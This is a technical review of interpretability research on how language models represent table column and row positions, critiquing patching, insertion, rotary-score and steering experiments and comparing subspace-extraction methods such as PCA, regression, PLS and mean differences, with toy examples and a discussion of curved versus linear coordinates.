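Although the contrast is large, both interventions take place at the target cell. They show that certain heads write something important there, but not that the information came from a delimiter, because the experiment never changes a delimiter's activation. A more direct test would patch the pipe in front of the target cell, or block the cell's attention to pipes and check whether its coordinate disappears.

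Depth could also explain part of the contrast. In the same model, patching any token has almost no effect from layer 24 on, by which point the model has already started moving the answer to the end of the prompt. If the heads from the cell ranking are mostly in late layers, they would score near zero whatever they encode. Zhang and colleagues don't report which layers the two groups are in, or a score for 20 random heads from the same layers.

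The paper does not specify whether its swap moves the headers along with their columns. If it does, the answer to "age of Bo" is still "63", so the clean and corrupted runs have nearly the same logit difference and the effect score divides by a number close to zero. If only the values move, the answer changes to "Lima" and the score is well defined, but the patched cell contains different words in the two runs. Activations from the clean run could then restore "63" by carrying information about that word rather than a coordinate.

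The researchers could separate the two readings by taking the patch from another table where the same cell contains a third value, "58". If the heads carry a column number, the model should answer with the value in that column of its own table, whereas if they carry content, its answer should shift towards "58".

The row score of 0.527 means that the patch recovered only about half of the logit difference. Even if one accepts Zhang and colleagues' interpretation, the evidence for delimiter counting as they describe it is therefore weaker for rows than for columns.

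### Extra pipes and extra words

The third kind of evidence comes from changing the text. Zhang and colleagues inserted either additional pipes or random characters of the same length in tokens into the target's row, before or after the target column. Without any insertion, Qwen3-4B answered 72.6% of the questions correctly. (This is well below the 90.0% it achieved on the main benchmark, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

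| Inserted text | Before the target column | After the target column |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pipes | 26.2% | 68.8% |
| Random characters | 66.5% | 68.0% |

Inserting random characters before the target lowered performance by 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points, which Zhang and colleagues call negligible, while inserting pipes there lowered it by 46.4 points. Both insertions move the target by the same amount, so the comparison is good evidence against a head that finds the target at a fixed distance in tokens. It also shows that the number of inserted tokens matters much less than which tokens they are.

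Whether it shows counting is less clear, because an extra pipe changes the table. Suppose Bo's line becomes

```
Bo | | Lima | 63
```

while the header line still has three columns. Read strictly, the line now has an empty cell under "home", "Lima" under "age", and "63" in a fourth column that has no header. The correct answer to "What is the age of Bo?" is then "Lima", and a person who followed the delimiters would give it. The experiment marks this answer as wrong. Part of the fall to 26.2% may therefore consist of the model reading the altered table correctly, by counting or by some other method that respects cell boundaries.

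The malformed line could also cause errors unrelated to counting. If the model counts pipes, one extra pipe should make it return the value one place to the left of the original target. If the errors are unrelated to counting, the wrong answers should be scattered across the row or the table. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, but sorting the wrong answers by row and column, as Ma and colleagues did, could. Zhang and colleagues sort errors this way when they disable attention heads, but they report only accuracy for the inserted pipes.

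A fairer test would add delimiters that do not mark a boundary. In comma-separated files, a comma inside quotation marks belongs to the text of the cell:

```
name,home,age
Bo,"Lima, Peru",63
```

The table is well formed, and Bo's age is 63. A mechanism that counts every comma would place "63" in column 4, while one that recognizes cell boundaries would place it in column 3. Matched sentences without the extra comma would control for cell length.

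### The rotary interaction score

To answer a question about the table, the model also has to match the coordinate of the requested column with those of the cells. Zhang and colleagues argue that certain attention heads do this using RoPE's rotation of queries and keys. They call these "coordinate-encoding heads" and use the same name for the heads in the patching experiment, although they selected the two groups differently.

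To find the heads, they first average the query vectors at the column name in the question, over all prompts where the answer is in column j. This gives q̄_j. They average the key vectors of all cells in column l to get k̄_l. The averaging is meant to remove the meanings of individual words. They then rotate each average as if its column number were its token position and take the dot product:

S_{j,l} = RoPE(q̄_j, j)ᵀ RoPE(k̄_l, l).

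If a head matches columns, S should be high when j = l, on the diagonal of the score grid. Zhang and colleagues plot the scores of the 20 heads with the greatest contrast between the diagonal and the rest, and find a clear diagonal. They take this as strong evidence that the model navigates by column position.

The plot can't serve as evidence of this, because it shows only heads selected for having a diagonal. Even if the contrasts were pure noise, the top 20 of 1,000 heads would average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. But the selection doesn't explain why 90% of the chosen heads are in layers 17 to 23, where the cell probes also do best. Noise would have scattered them over the whole network.

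A more serious problem is that the rotation can produce a diagonal by itself. RoPE depends only on relative position, so the score equals q̄_jᵀ R^(l−j) k̄_l. On the diagonal the two rotations cancel, and away from it they turn the vectors apart. If a single pair of entries turns by one radian per position, and the query and key are both (1, 0) for every column, the score is cos(l − j), which is 1 on the diagonal, 0.54 one column away and −0.42 two columns away. These vectors contain no information about columns, so the diagonal comes entirely from the column numbers that the researchers put into the formula.

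Qwen3-4B never performs this calculation, because it rotates by token position. In the running example, "age" in the question is token 24. Its offset is −5 to "63" and −11 to "41", although both cells are in the third column and the formula gives both an offset of zero. The offset to "Lima" is −7, between the two. If the question came before the table, as in Zhang and colleagues' sample prompt, the causal mask would prevent "age" from attending to the cells.

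The Llama models' diagonals are strongly negative. The diagonal is where the column matches, so a low score there would turn attention away from the relevant column, whereas Zhang and colleagues suggest that these heads suppress irrelevant columns. A negative score also doesn't imply suppression, because attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 10 from every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged.

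The researchers could quickly check this by shuffling the column labels of the queries and keys before averaging them. If the diagonal remains, it comes from the rotation. For a conclusive test, they would select heads on one set of tables and test them on another, using the token offsets of real prompts. They would take the query from one table and the keys from a second table with unrelated headers, so that only a shared column number could produce a match. They would also vary the cell lengths so that token distance would not predict the column. If the diagonal appeared under those conditions but not with shuffled labels, that would show that the heads compare column coordinates.

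### How attention heads rewrite token position

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) gives a better-controlled example of heads that compute a position, using ordinary text. It studies GPT-2 small, which adds a learned absolute-position vector to each token's residual stream at the input instead of using RoPE. Every token therefore starts with a code for its place in the sequence.

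Adler and colleagues found five heads in the second and third layers that write this position into the residual stream again, mostly in new directions. Among occurrences of the same token, position accounts for 90% to 99% of the variation in these heads' outputs. Ten directions contain 99.8% of the variance of the original position code, but only 0.2% to 18.8% of the variance of the new one, depending on the head.

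To test whether the model needs the second code, the researchers removed a 20-dimensional subspace containing most of it from the outputs of the five heads, leaving the original code in place. The model's average next-token loss rose by 0.0117 nats, which corresponds to a probability about 1.2% lower for the correct token. Removing the same subspace from other heads in the second layer raised the loss by only 0.0003 nats, and removing a random subspace of equal size raised it by 0.0011. Removing the second code from the five heads raised the loss most for tokens inside numbers, by 0.028 nats, and changed attention patterns most in third-layer heads.

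Three of the five heads attend mainly to the marker at the beginning of the sequence. The marker's vector is the same for every later token, so the heads can't be copying a position from it. Instead, the strength of their attention to the marker closely tracks the current token's position, with an R² between 0.91 and 0.996. Each head adds a multiple of a fixed vector, and the size of the multiple encodes the position. A pipe that counts by its attention to the latest newline would produce its output in the same way.

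The paper's main text nevertheless describes all five heads as moving the position of the token they attend to. The evidence for this is weak for the other two heads. One usually attends to the token just before the current one, and this analysis can barely distinguish the two tokens' positions. The other attends to tokens at widely varying distances, but its output follows the position of the current token, and the distance to the attended token explains nothing further. The experiments therefore show heads computing a new version of a position that is already available at the token, not transferring one from elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues' account requires both a computation at the pipe and a transfer to the cell.

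GPT-2 small also has an easier task than a model that counts delimiters, because it receives the position as part of its input. Adler and colleagues found no such group of early heads in Gemma-2-2B, which uses RoPE like the Qwen and Llama models in the table experiments. Researchers could still apply their ablation to Qwen3-4B by removing the subspace in which the delimiter heads write a column number, only from those heads and only at the pipes. They could then compare the drop in lookup accuracy with the drop from removing the same subspace from other heads.

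## Methods that extract a subspace from activations

A researcher has to decide which directions belong to the subspace that holds a column number before removing it or steering along it. Several methods extract directions from a set of activations. Each optimizes a different objective, so they can return perpendicular directions from the same activations.

A toy model with only three entries in its residual stream makes the differences easy to calculate. Its tables have five columns, and c is the column index minus its average, so c runs from −2 to 2. The activation at a cell is

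h = (c + ε, s, 2c).

The first entry is the column plus noise ε, which has variance 1. The second is a large signal s with variance 100 that has nothing to do with the column, such as the topic of the table. The third is a clean copy of the column at double strength. Later layers read only the first entry. If all columns are equally common, c has variance 2, and the covariance matrix of the activations is

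```
        3     0     4
Σ  =    0   100     0
        4     0     8
```

### Difference of means

The simplest method averages the activations in each column and subtracts one average from the next: d = μ_(j+1) − μ_j. In the toy model, the noise and the irrelevant signal average out, so the mean for column c is (c, 0, 2c) and the difference between adjacent columns is (1, 0, 2). The average activation moves in this direction as the column number increases.

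Zhang and colleagues get their steering vector this way, by averaging the differences between adjacent column headers over layers 17 to 23. Averaging adjacent differences has a side effect. In tables with K columns, all the terms in between cancel:

[(μ_2 − μ_1) + … + (μ_K − μ_(K−1))] / (K − 1) = (μ_K − μ_1) / (K − 1).

The result depends only on the first and last columns, so it would look like a step of one column even if the columns in between were far from a straight line. Mixing tables of different widths makes the cancellation incomplete but doesn't solve the problem.

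For labels with many values, *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens et al., 2026) takes the difference between every pair of class means, stacks the differences in a matrix and applies singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the matrix each accounts for. The differences between five column means span at most four dimensions. In the toy model they are all multiples of (1, 0, 2), so they span only one.

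### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) ignores the labels. It finds the unit vector v that maximizes the variance of the projections, vᵀΣv, then repeats the search among directions perpendicular to those already found. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui put one activation in each row of a matrix M, factorize it as M = USVᵀ, and use the subspace spanned by the first few columns of V.

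In the toy model, the first principal component is (0, 1, 0), the irrelevant signal. The second is (0.48, 0, 0.87), only 2.4 degrees from the mean difference. PCA therefore finds the column but ranks it second, because it orders components only by variance. Dai and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using sentences that share a template, so little varies except the items and their order.

High variance is a poor guide to importance in real models too. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, used PCA as a baseline on GPT-2 Small. At one layer, the leading 32 of the 768 components held about 78% of the residual stream's variance. Replacing those 32 with their values from a prompt in which two names were swapped changed the logit difference by 0.22. Replacing the 192 components with the least variance changed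 it by 1.48. The effect per component was about the same in both cases, although each leading component had roughly 200 times as much variance as each of the 192.

Some researchers apply PCA to differences between paired activations, which removes whatever the two have in common. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a version that first centres the differences. If every pair is in the same order, such as right column minus left column, centring subtracts the mean difference, which is the signal. In the toy model, the third entry of every such difference is 2, so centring makes it 0 and leaves only noise and the irrelevant signal. Reversing a random half of the pairs prevents this.

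### Regression weights

A researcher can also treat the weights of a linear probe as a direction. Without a penalty, the weights that minimize the squared error are

w = Σ⁻¹ Cov(h, c),

where Cov(h, c) lists the covariance of each entry with the column. In the toy model this list is (2, 0, 4) and the weights are (0, 0, 0.5). Half of the third entry is exactly c, so any weight on the first entry would only add noise. The regression direction is therefore (0, 0, 1), and the probe has an R² of 1.

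Regression weights describe how to read the column from an activation, not where the activation stores it. They can be nonzero even on an entry that contains no column information. Suppose the activation is (c + n, n), where c is the column and n is noise. The perfect probe subtracts the second entry from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), although the second entry is pure noise. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* notes that decoders often give weight to sources with no relevant signal in order to cancel correlated noise.

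When each activation has more entries than there are training examples, the weights also depend on the fitting procedure. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), logistic regression classified every training example correctly for all 148 concepts tested. On such data, plain gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, while the Adam optimizer reaches a significantly different direction, even when both probes classify every training example correctly.

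### Partial least squares

Partial least squares (PLS) looks for the direction whose projection covaries most with the label:

w₁ = the w of length one that maximizes Cov(w·h, c).

Covariance is correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so for a direction to have high covariance with the column, the activations' projection onto it must both track the column and vary substantially. The direction that maximizes covariance is Cov(h, c), scaled to length one. In the toy model, this is (1, 0, 2)/√5, the same direction as the difference of means.

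PLS then removes from the activations everything that this first projection predicts and repeats the search on the remainder. In the toy model, the first two directions span the plane of the first and third entries. The best prediction from that plane is again the regression probe, so a two-component PLS subspace contains both the mean-difference and regression directions.

### One column, three ablations

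The next table shows the effect of removing each direction by projection ablation. The R² column shows how well the projection onto that direction alone predicts the column coordinate.

| Method | Direction | R² | First entry after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, first component | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | c + ε |
| Regression | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | c + ε |
| Difference of means, or PLS with one component | (1, 0, 2)/√5 | 0.98 | 0.8ε |

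Ablating the regression direction sets the third entry to zero and leaves (c + ε, s, 0). Later layers read only the first entry, so the output does not change, even though the ablation removes everything the probe was reading.

For the mean difference, the projection of h onto the direction is (5c + ε)/√5. Subtracting that part gives

h′ = (c + ε, s, 2c) − (c + 0.2ε) × (1, 0, 2) = (0.8ε, s, −0.4ε).

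The column has disappeared from the first entry, and the model can no longer use it.

A researcher who ablates the regression direction would wrongly conclude that this model doesn't use the column, while one who ablates the mean difference would conclude that it does. Both could say that they removed "the subspace that encodes the column", so that phrase is ambiguous unless the researcher names the method.

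The mean difference works here because removing every direction that separates the column means leaves all columns with the same average activation, and no linear probe can then do better than a constant guess. Other information about the column can survive. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that projecting a concept out of a vision model's activations can leave traces in their covariance, which a quadratic probe can recover.

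No method in the table returns (1, 0, 0), the direction that later layers read. Activations and labels alone can't reveal it, because they contain nothing about what happens downstream. (Distributed alignment search uses the model's output as well.)

Zhang and colleagues use probe weights to decode the column and header differences to steer it. Their R² of 0.954 therefore applies to the probe direction, while their steering results apply to the header-difference direction. The two directions may be close in Qwen3-4B, but neither result establishes that.

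### When the methods agree

Suppose the activation is a constant, plus c times a fixed vector δ, plus a remainder. Given enough data, all four methods return δ if the remainder is independent of the column and has the same variance in every direction. In the toy model, this would mean adding equal, independent noise to each entry of (c, 0, 2c). The noise would then not bias regression toward the third entry, and PCA would find the column because it would be the largest source of variance.

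Real activations are anisotropic, meaning that their variance is much larger in some directions than in others. "Everything else" includes the words in the cell, the row and the topic, and none of these varies equally in all directions. Regression gives less weight to the noisy directions, whereas PCA tends to select them because their variance is high.

Anisotropy also affects the difference of means and PLS when data are limited. With 100 cells, the chance covariance between s and c in the toy model is typically about 1.4 and the true covariance vector has length 4.5, so the PLS direction tilts about 17 degrees towards the irrelevant entry. With 10,000 cells, the tilt is below 2 degrees.

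If the covariance matrix is known, a formula by Haufe and colleagues converts regression weights into the corresponding pattern in the activations. For a single label, the version in *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* becomes

a = Σw / Var(w·h).

In the toy model, Σw is (2, 0, 4) and the variance of the prediction is 2, so a = (1, 0, 2), which is the mean difference. A researcher who has fitted only a probe can therefore recover the other direction.

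A ridge penalty moves the weights the same way. In the toy model, the ratio of the first weight to the third is κ/(2 + 2κ), where κ is the penalty λ divided by the number of examples n. The direction is (0, 0, 1) at κ = 0 and (1, 0, 4) at κ = 1, and it approaches (1, 0, 2) for very large κ. Ablating (1, 0, 4) leaves 47% of the column signal in the first entry. The result of an ablation can therefore depend on the penalty, which researchers usually choose for its effect on prediction.

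Correlated labels cause a different kind of disagreement, and here the difference of means does worse. Suppose one entry holds the column c and another holds the token position p = 2c + r, where r is variation from cell lengths, independent of c and with variance 1. Regression gives p no weight and returns (1, 0), because the first entry already predicts the column perfectly. The mean difference is (1, 2), because moving one column to the right also moves the cell two tokens along on average. PCA returns about (1, 2.2). Ablating the mean difference reduces the variance of the position entry from 9 to 0.04, so a model that relies only on position would fail, and so would one that relies on the column.

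If the vectors come from header lines and every header is one token long, adjacent headers are always two tokens apart, r is zero, and no method can separate column from position on that data. With headers of varying length, a researcher could compare columns at the same token position, or regress the activations on column and position and keep only the column's coefficients.

### Choosing the rank

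A perfectly straight column coordinate needs one direction, but a real one may need more, and Appapogu and colleagues point out that the rank of a concept is generally not known in advance. A common rule for PCA is to keep enough components to explain a set share of the variance, such as 90%. In the toy model, the first component alone explains that much but contains no information about the column.

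Prediction on held-out tables is a better guide. In the toy model, PCA needs two components to reach an R² of 0.98 and three to reach 1, while PLS needs one and two, respectively. Dai and colleagues plot R² against the number of PLS components in the same way. When a box in their prompts could hold several objects, predicting where in the text all its objects appeared took more than 20 components, far more than when each box held one object.

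The rank with the highest score isn't always the best one for an intervention. In the toy model, going from one PLS component to two raises R² by only 0.02, but ablating both sets the first entry to zero, which also removes its noise. In a real model, that noise could be information about something else. With enough data, using as many components as the activation has entries would always predict as well as possible, but ablating them all would erase the whole activation.

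*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) projects probe weights onto the leading principal components. In the toy model, projecting onto two components turns the regression direction (0, 0, 1) into (0.48, 0, 0.87), which is close to the mean difference. Projecting onto one component gives zero, so whether the method works depends on how many components are kept.

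An affine subspace has both directions and an offset, which is a point that the subspace passes through. Appapogu and colleagues compared 10 methods on six concepts and four models, and found that affine subspaces steered more reliably than single directions or subspaces through the origin. Much of the advantage came from the offset rather than the choice of directions.

### Principal angles

Principal angles measure how much two subspaces overlap. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to all those already chosen. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of UᵀV.

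A floor and a wall, for example, have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees, because they share the line where they meet. In the toy model, the planes from two-component PCA and two-component PLS have the same angles. They share the second principal component, and the other direction in the PCA plane is the irrelevant signal. The average angle, 45 degrees, would not show that the planes share a direction.

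In high dimensions, random subspaces of low rank are nearly perpendicular. The squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1, so each of the d entries of a random unit vector has an expected square of 1/d. The same is true of its squared projection onto any fixed direction, so the typical cosine between two random directions is 1/√d. For Llama-3.1-8B, where d is 4,096, this is 0.016, an angle of about 89 degrees. For random subspaces of ranks k and m, the largest cosine is roughly (√k + √m)/√d, so two subspaces of rank 10 in this model would have a smallest angle of about 84 degrees.

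By that standard, the 27-degree angle between the regression direction and the mean difference in the toy model would count as strong agreement in a real network. Yet ablating one of these directions removes the column from the output, while ablating the other has no effect.

Random directions are also too lenient a baseline, because anisotropic activations bias unrelated estimates towards the same dominant directions. If one direction out of 4,096 holds half the variance and the others share the rest equally, the typical cosine between two independent noise vectors rises from 0.016 to 0.34. Rerunning both methods on shuffled labels and measuring the angles between the results gives a fairer baseline.

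### Dividing the space without labels

Huang and Hahn's own method divides the whole residual stream into perpendicular subspaces without using any labels. It learns a rotation R and cuts each rotated activation into blocks. Within every block, it finds each activation's nearest neighbour and adjusts R to minimize

(1/N) Σ_s Σ_n ‖(Rh_n)^(s) − (Rh_n*)^(s)‖,

where s numbers the blocks, n numbers the N activations, and n* is the nearest neighbour of n in block s. If a block contains a single variable, such as the previous token, many activations nearly coincide there. If it mixes two variables, a close neighbour has to match on both, and the distances grow.

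The method also sets the rank of each subspace. For GPT-2 Small it starts with blocks of 32 dimensions and regularly estimates the mutual information between them, which measures how much information one block carries about another. It merges pairs whose mutual information exceeds a threshold and continues training. The best settings gave 11 to 13 subspaces in each of the four layers studied.

Two of these subspaces, in layers 4 and 9, each have 32 dimensions and appear to encode token position. To interpret a subspace, Huang and Hahn projected one activation onto it and searched about 1.2 million other activations for similar projections. In the layer 4 subspace, tokens near positions 118, 384 and 565 each matched tokens at nearly the same position in unrelated texts. Raising the cosine similarity threshold from 0.85 to 0.99 narrowed the range of matched positions further. Huang and Hahn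 based this interpretation on individual examples and gave no score for how accurately the subspace encodes position.

Huang and Hahn also tested their partition causally by replacing one subspace at a time with its value from another prompt. They tested five pieces of information that known circuits use, including the previous token and the starting year of an event. In the year test, replacing one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of valid answers by 0.297, and replacing any other lowered it by at most 0.054. The reductions for the two subspaces with the most variance were 0.007 and 0.012.

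To summarize such results, they used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 when a single subspace has all the effect. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of sparse autoencoder features, at most 0.38 for PCA and 0.21 for random directions. However, 0.71 is the best result from 24 settings, which they ranked by these same tests. The lowest was 0.52, still above PCA.

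None of the five tests addresses token position. Replacing the position subspace in the year test lowered the probability by only 0.003, but the two prompts have the same token positions, so the replacement had almost nothing to change. It is still unknown whether GPT-2 Small uses these subspaces as a position code.

The method would be difficult to apply to tables for two reasons. A column coordinate that spans one or two directions would occupy a small part of a 32-dimensional block, so a researcher would still need labels to find it. The merging step could also combine row index with token position, because each carries much information about the other in row-major text. Huang and Hahn expect the same merging for a city's country and continent.

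## Whether the geometry is a straight line or a curve

The methods in the previous section all return straight directions, even when the activations lie on a curve. The claim that a column index has a linear geometry therefore needs separate evidence. "Linear" can also mean at least four things here.

### Four meanings of "linear"

Each meaning is a claim about the average activations of the columns:

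1. Linear readout: some weighted sum of the entries gives the column index.
2. Low rank: the averages lie in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than there are columns.
3. Straight line: the averages lie on a single line.
4. Equal spacing: neighbouring columns on that line are the same distance apart.

Each of the first three examples below satisfies one claim but not the next.

| Claim | Average activation for column c | Why the next claim fails |
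|---|---|---|
| Linear readout | c in the first entry, and a 1 in an entry reserved for that column | 20 columns span 19 dimensions |
| Low rank | (c, c²) | The points lie on a parabola |
| Straight line | (c², 0) | The gaps are 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on |
| Equal spacing | (c, 0) | |

Equal spacing on a line implies the other three claims, but low rank doesn't guarantee a linear readout. If the twelve months lie evenly around a circle, they have rank 2, but the best linear readout of the month's number has an R² of only 0.63. A good linear readout doesn't guarantee equal spacing either. If five columns lie at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 on a line, a linear readout of the index has an R² of 0.96, about the same as the 0.954 of the best column probe in Qwen3-4B.

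Zhang and colleagues make the strongest of the four claims. They conclude from steering experiments that the model encodes columns as equidistant points along one direction.

### Steering from one column to another

Zhang and colleagues steer with the average header difference described in the previous section, which they call the unit shift vector v. They calculated it over 100 samples, from activations in layers 17 to 23 at each column header and the token just before it. To move the model by k columns, they add kαv at the same two token positions, with α = 8 and negative k for shifts to the left. If the model reads a column number at the header, this addition should make it look in a different column.

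They report that multiples of v consistently steer the model to the column k steps away. In a second experiment, they extracted a separate vector for each distance k from headers k columns apart, and compared it with sums of two other vectors, such as the one-step and three-step vectors for a shift of four columns. The next table gives the effect scores from this experiment.

| Shift in columns | Direct vector | Sums of two vectors |
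|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.367 | 0.357 to 0.370 |
| −3 | 0.361 | 0.350 to 0.364 |
| −2 | 0.310 | 0.284 to 0.305 |
| −1 | 0.301 | 0.242 to 0.280 |
| +1 | 0.197 | 0.191 to 0.282 |
| +2 | 0.454 | 0.410 to 0.499 |
| +3 | 0.467 | 0.466 to 0.479 |
| +4 | 1.079 | 1.004 to 1.238 |

The sums mostly score close to the direct vectors, which Zhang and colleagues take as confirmation of a linear subspace. (They list 68 sums, but only 36 are different, because the order of addition doesn't matter.)

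The eight direct scores are uneven, though all would be near 1 if every vector moved the model to its target. The score for a shift of four columns to the right is more than double the score for three to the right, and the score for four to the left is only a third of that for four to the right. Neither difference would be expected if the columns were equally spaced. Some of the unevenness may come from the choice of tables, since a shift of four is possible only in tables with at least five columns and only from some of their headers. Without error ranges or a comparison with random vectors of the same length, it is hard to tell how much of the pattern is noise.

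Most of the scores are also too low to show that the model switched columns. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which runs define 0 and 1. If 0 is the unsteered run, 1 is a run whose question asks for the target column, and each run favours its own answer by the same margin, then the two answers tie at 0.5. Of the eight direct vectors, only the one for +4 scores higher, and the other seven on average leave the original answer ahead. A count of how often the model's answer changed to the target cell would show whether it switched, but the paper gives only effect scores.

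The coefficient of 8 is also a problem for equal spacing, because a shift of one column adds eight times the average distance between neighbouring headers. If the model read its position directly from an evenly spaced line, that would move it eight columns, and a shift of four would move it 32 columns in tables that have at most 20. The model may need the larger shift because it reads only part of this direction, or because it has already copied column numbers to other tokens before layer 17. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one step along the vector corresponds to one column in the model.

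The paper has no steering test for rows, so its evidence for a linear geometry covers only columns. A row test would be harder to interpret because neighbouring row headers are a whole line of tokens apart, so their average difference would include a large change in token position.

### Why the sums had to match

The agreement between sums and direct vectors is weak evidence because it follows almost entirely from how averages work. Let μ_j be the average activation of column j. Then

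(μ_(j+a) − μ_j) + (μ_(j+a+b) − μ_(j+a)) = μ_(j+a+b) − μ_j

for any arrangement of the columns, because the middle column cancels. If a researcher averages all three differences over the same starting columns, the sum test can't fail. Zhang and colleagues describe averaging over all columns at a given distance, so the starting columns differ somewhat near the edges of the table. Only those edge effects can make the sum differ from the direct vector.

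Even the edge effects can cancel. If five columns lie at 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 on one axis, the one-step shifts are 3, 5, 7 and 9, which average 6, and the two-step shifts are 8, 12 and 16, which average 12. Two average one-step shifts therefore add up exactly to the average two-step shift, although no two gaps are equal. The average three-step and four-step shifts are 18 and 24, so every other combination also adds up exactly.

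Curves can also pass this test. On the parabola (c, c²), the average one-step shift is (1, 6) and the average two-step shift is double that, (2, 12). If five columns lie evenly around a half-circle of radius 1, all the average shifts point along the diameter, and two one-step shifts add up to a length of 1.00, compared with 1.14 for the direct two-step shift. In all these cases, the sum and the direct vector are nearly identical before they are injected into the model, so similar effects on the output are weak evidence about the model's geometry.

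A researcher could detect the problem by calculating each step between adjacent columns separately, d_j = μ_(j+1) − μ_j, in tables of the same width, instead of averaging over columns. On an evenly spaced line, all steps are the same vector, so the difference between successive steps is zero. In the example with squares, that difference is 2 every time. On the half-circle, each step has the same length but turns 45 degrees from the one before.

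Neighbouring steps need to be computed from separate sets of tables. Otherwise, the column average they share is added in one and subtracted in the other, so noise alone would give them an expected cosine of about −0.5.

The same test works for steering. A researcher would measure the step from column 1 to column 2 and add it at column 4. If each column sits at the square of its number, this moves the activation from 16 to 19, well short of column 5 at 25. If the step works as well at column 4 as the step measured from column 4 to column 5, that is evidence of equal spacing.

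A ratio of distances can measure bending alone. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the distance along the surface formed by the activations by the straight-line distance, and reports substantial distortion that varied from concept to concept. For column averages, the corresponding ratio is the length of the path through all the columns divided by the direct distance from first to last. This ratio is 1.53 for the half-circle. It is 1 for any straight line, including the one with columns unevenly spaced at squares, so it can't replace comparing individual steps.

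### A count of characters that lies on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* provides the most detailed evidence for a curved coordinate. It studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicts newlines in the right places with high probability. To do so, it has to track the number of characters since the last newline, although its input contains only tokens of varying length.

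This character count follows a curve in the residual stream, although a linear probe after an early layer predicts it with an R² of 0.985. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components explain 95% of the variance, and in the first three the counts trace a twisting curve that resembles a helix.

Two other measurements support this. The researchers found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, with wider ranges at higher counts. They also found a wave pattern, which they call ringing, in the similarity between average activations. The similarity is positive for nearby counts, negative for counts further apart, and positive again for counts further apart still. If the counts lay on a straight line, similarity to a given count would never rise again with distance.

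The curve is a sum of nearly straight pieces. In the first layer, the output of each important head varies almost along one line. A head attends to the latest newline for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens, and different heads switch at different distances. The sum of their outputs bends because each output changes mostly over a different range. The outputs of five such heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and using eleven heads from the first two layers raises this to 0.97.

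The study also has a small result on large synthetic Markdown tables, where probes for individual row and column numbers have the same ringing and form a curve like the seam of a baseball in three dimensions. This is direct evidence against a straight line for table coordinates, but in a different model from Qwen3-4B. The evidence consists of plots of probe weights, which can point in different directions from the activations, and the study did not test whether the model uses these curves.

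### Resolution and range

A curve lets a model keep many values distinguishable without very large activations. Suppose later layers can distinguish neighbouring counts only if they are one unit apart. On a straight line, 150 counts cover 149 units, so the ends are 74.5 units from the middle. On a circle, the same spacing needs a radius of about 24, but count 150 lies next to count 1. With more dimensions, the curve can keep counts 1 and 150 apart and fold into a smaller space.

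Long lines also make high counts hard to separate. Each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it, so the layer responds mostly to the activation's direction, not its length. Points far out on a line lie in almost the same direction.

To explain the ripples, the researchers start from an ideal in which each count's vector is similar to those of nearby counts and perpendicular to all the others. This needs about as many dimensions as there are counts, but the best approximation in five dimensions has ripples like those in the model. In a simulation, 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attract their neighbours, repel the rest, and settle into a similar curve. The researchers call such rippled representations optimal, but they are optimal for the similarity pattern the researchers chose, and the simulation doesn't show that training optimizes for that pattern.

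The advantage of bending also depends on the range of values. In the same model, two dimensions hold 92% of the variance in the representation of the number of characters remaining in the line, studied for values below 40. Near the end of the network, where the researchers compared values up to 15, the curvature is only moderate, which they attribute to the smaller range. Zhang and colleagues' tables have at most 20 columns, so the six-dimensional curve for 150 counts is a poor guide to how strongly the representation of a column index should bend.

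### Comparing two positions

Curvature also helps attention heads compare two numbers. An attention score is a dot product, and if both numbers lie on straight lines, the score contains their product. Suppose a head looks for column j among cells in columns l. With both on a line, the part of the score that depends on l is

(aj + b) × l,

where a and b are constants. For any given j, this rises or falls steadily with l, so the highest score always goes to the first or last column. The head can't select a column in the middle.

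A curve solves the problem. If the cells lie on the parabola (l, l²) and the query is (2j, −1), the score is

2jl − l² = j² − (l − j)²,

which is highest when l = j. For j = 3, the scores of columns 1 to 5 are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. A circle works too, because the dot product of two points on it depends on the angle between them.

Zhang and colleagues propose that columns are equally spaced along one direction and that attention heads find the target by matching column indices. A head can't match indices using a straight line alone, so both proposals could be true only if something in the model bends the line. The rescaling before each layer bends it into an arc, but only slightly if the column accounts for a small part of the activation. An MLP could also turn a straight code at the headers into a curved one before the cells use it.

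*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* traces in detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku compares the current line's character count with the line width. Newline tokens carry the width of the line that has just ended, on a separate curve from the count. Certain attention heads, called boundary heads, rotate the two curves relative to each other so that a count of i lines up with a width slightly greater than i. These heads attend strongly to the newline when only a few characters remain in the line, whatever the width of the text.

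The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous about how many characters remain. One head, for example, produces similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain. Other heads in the same layer use different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes the values.

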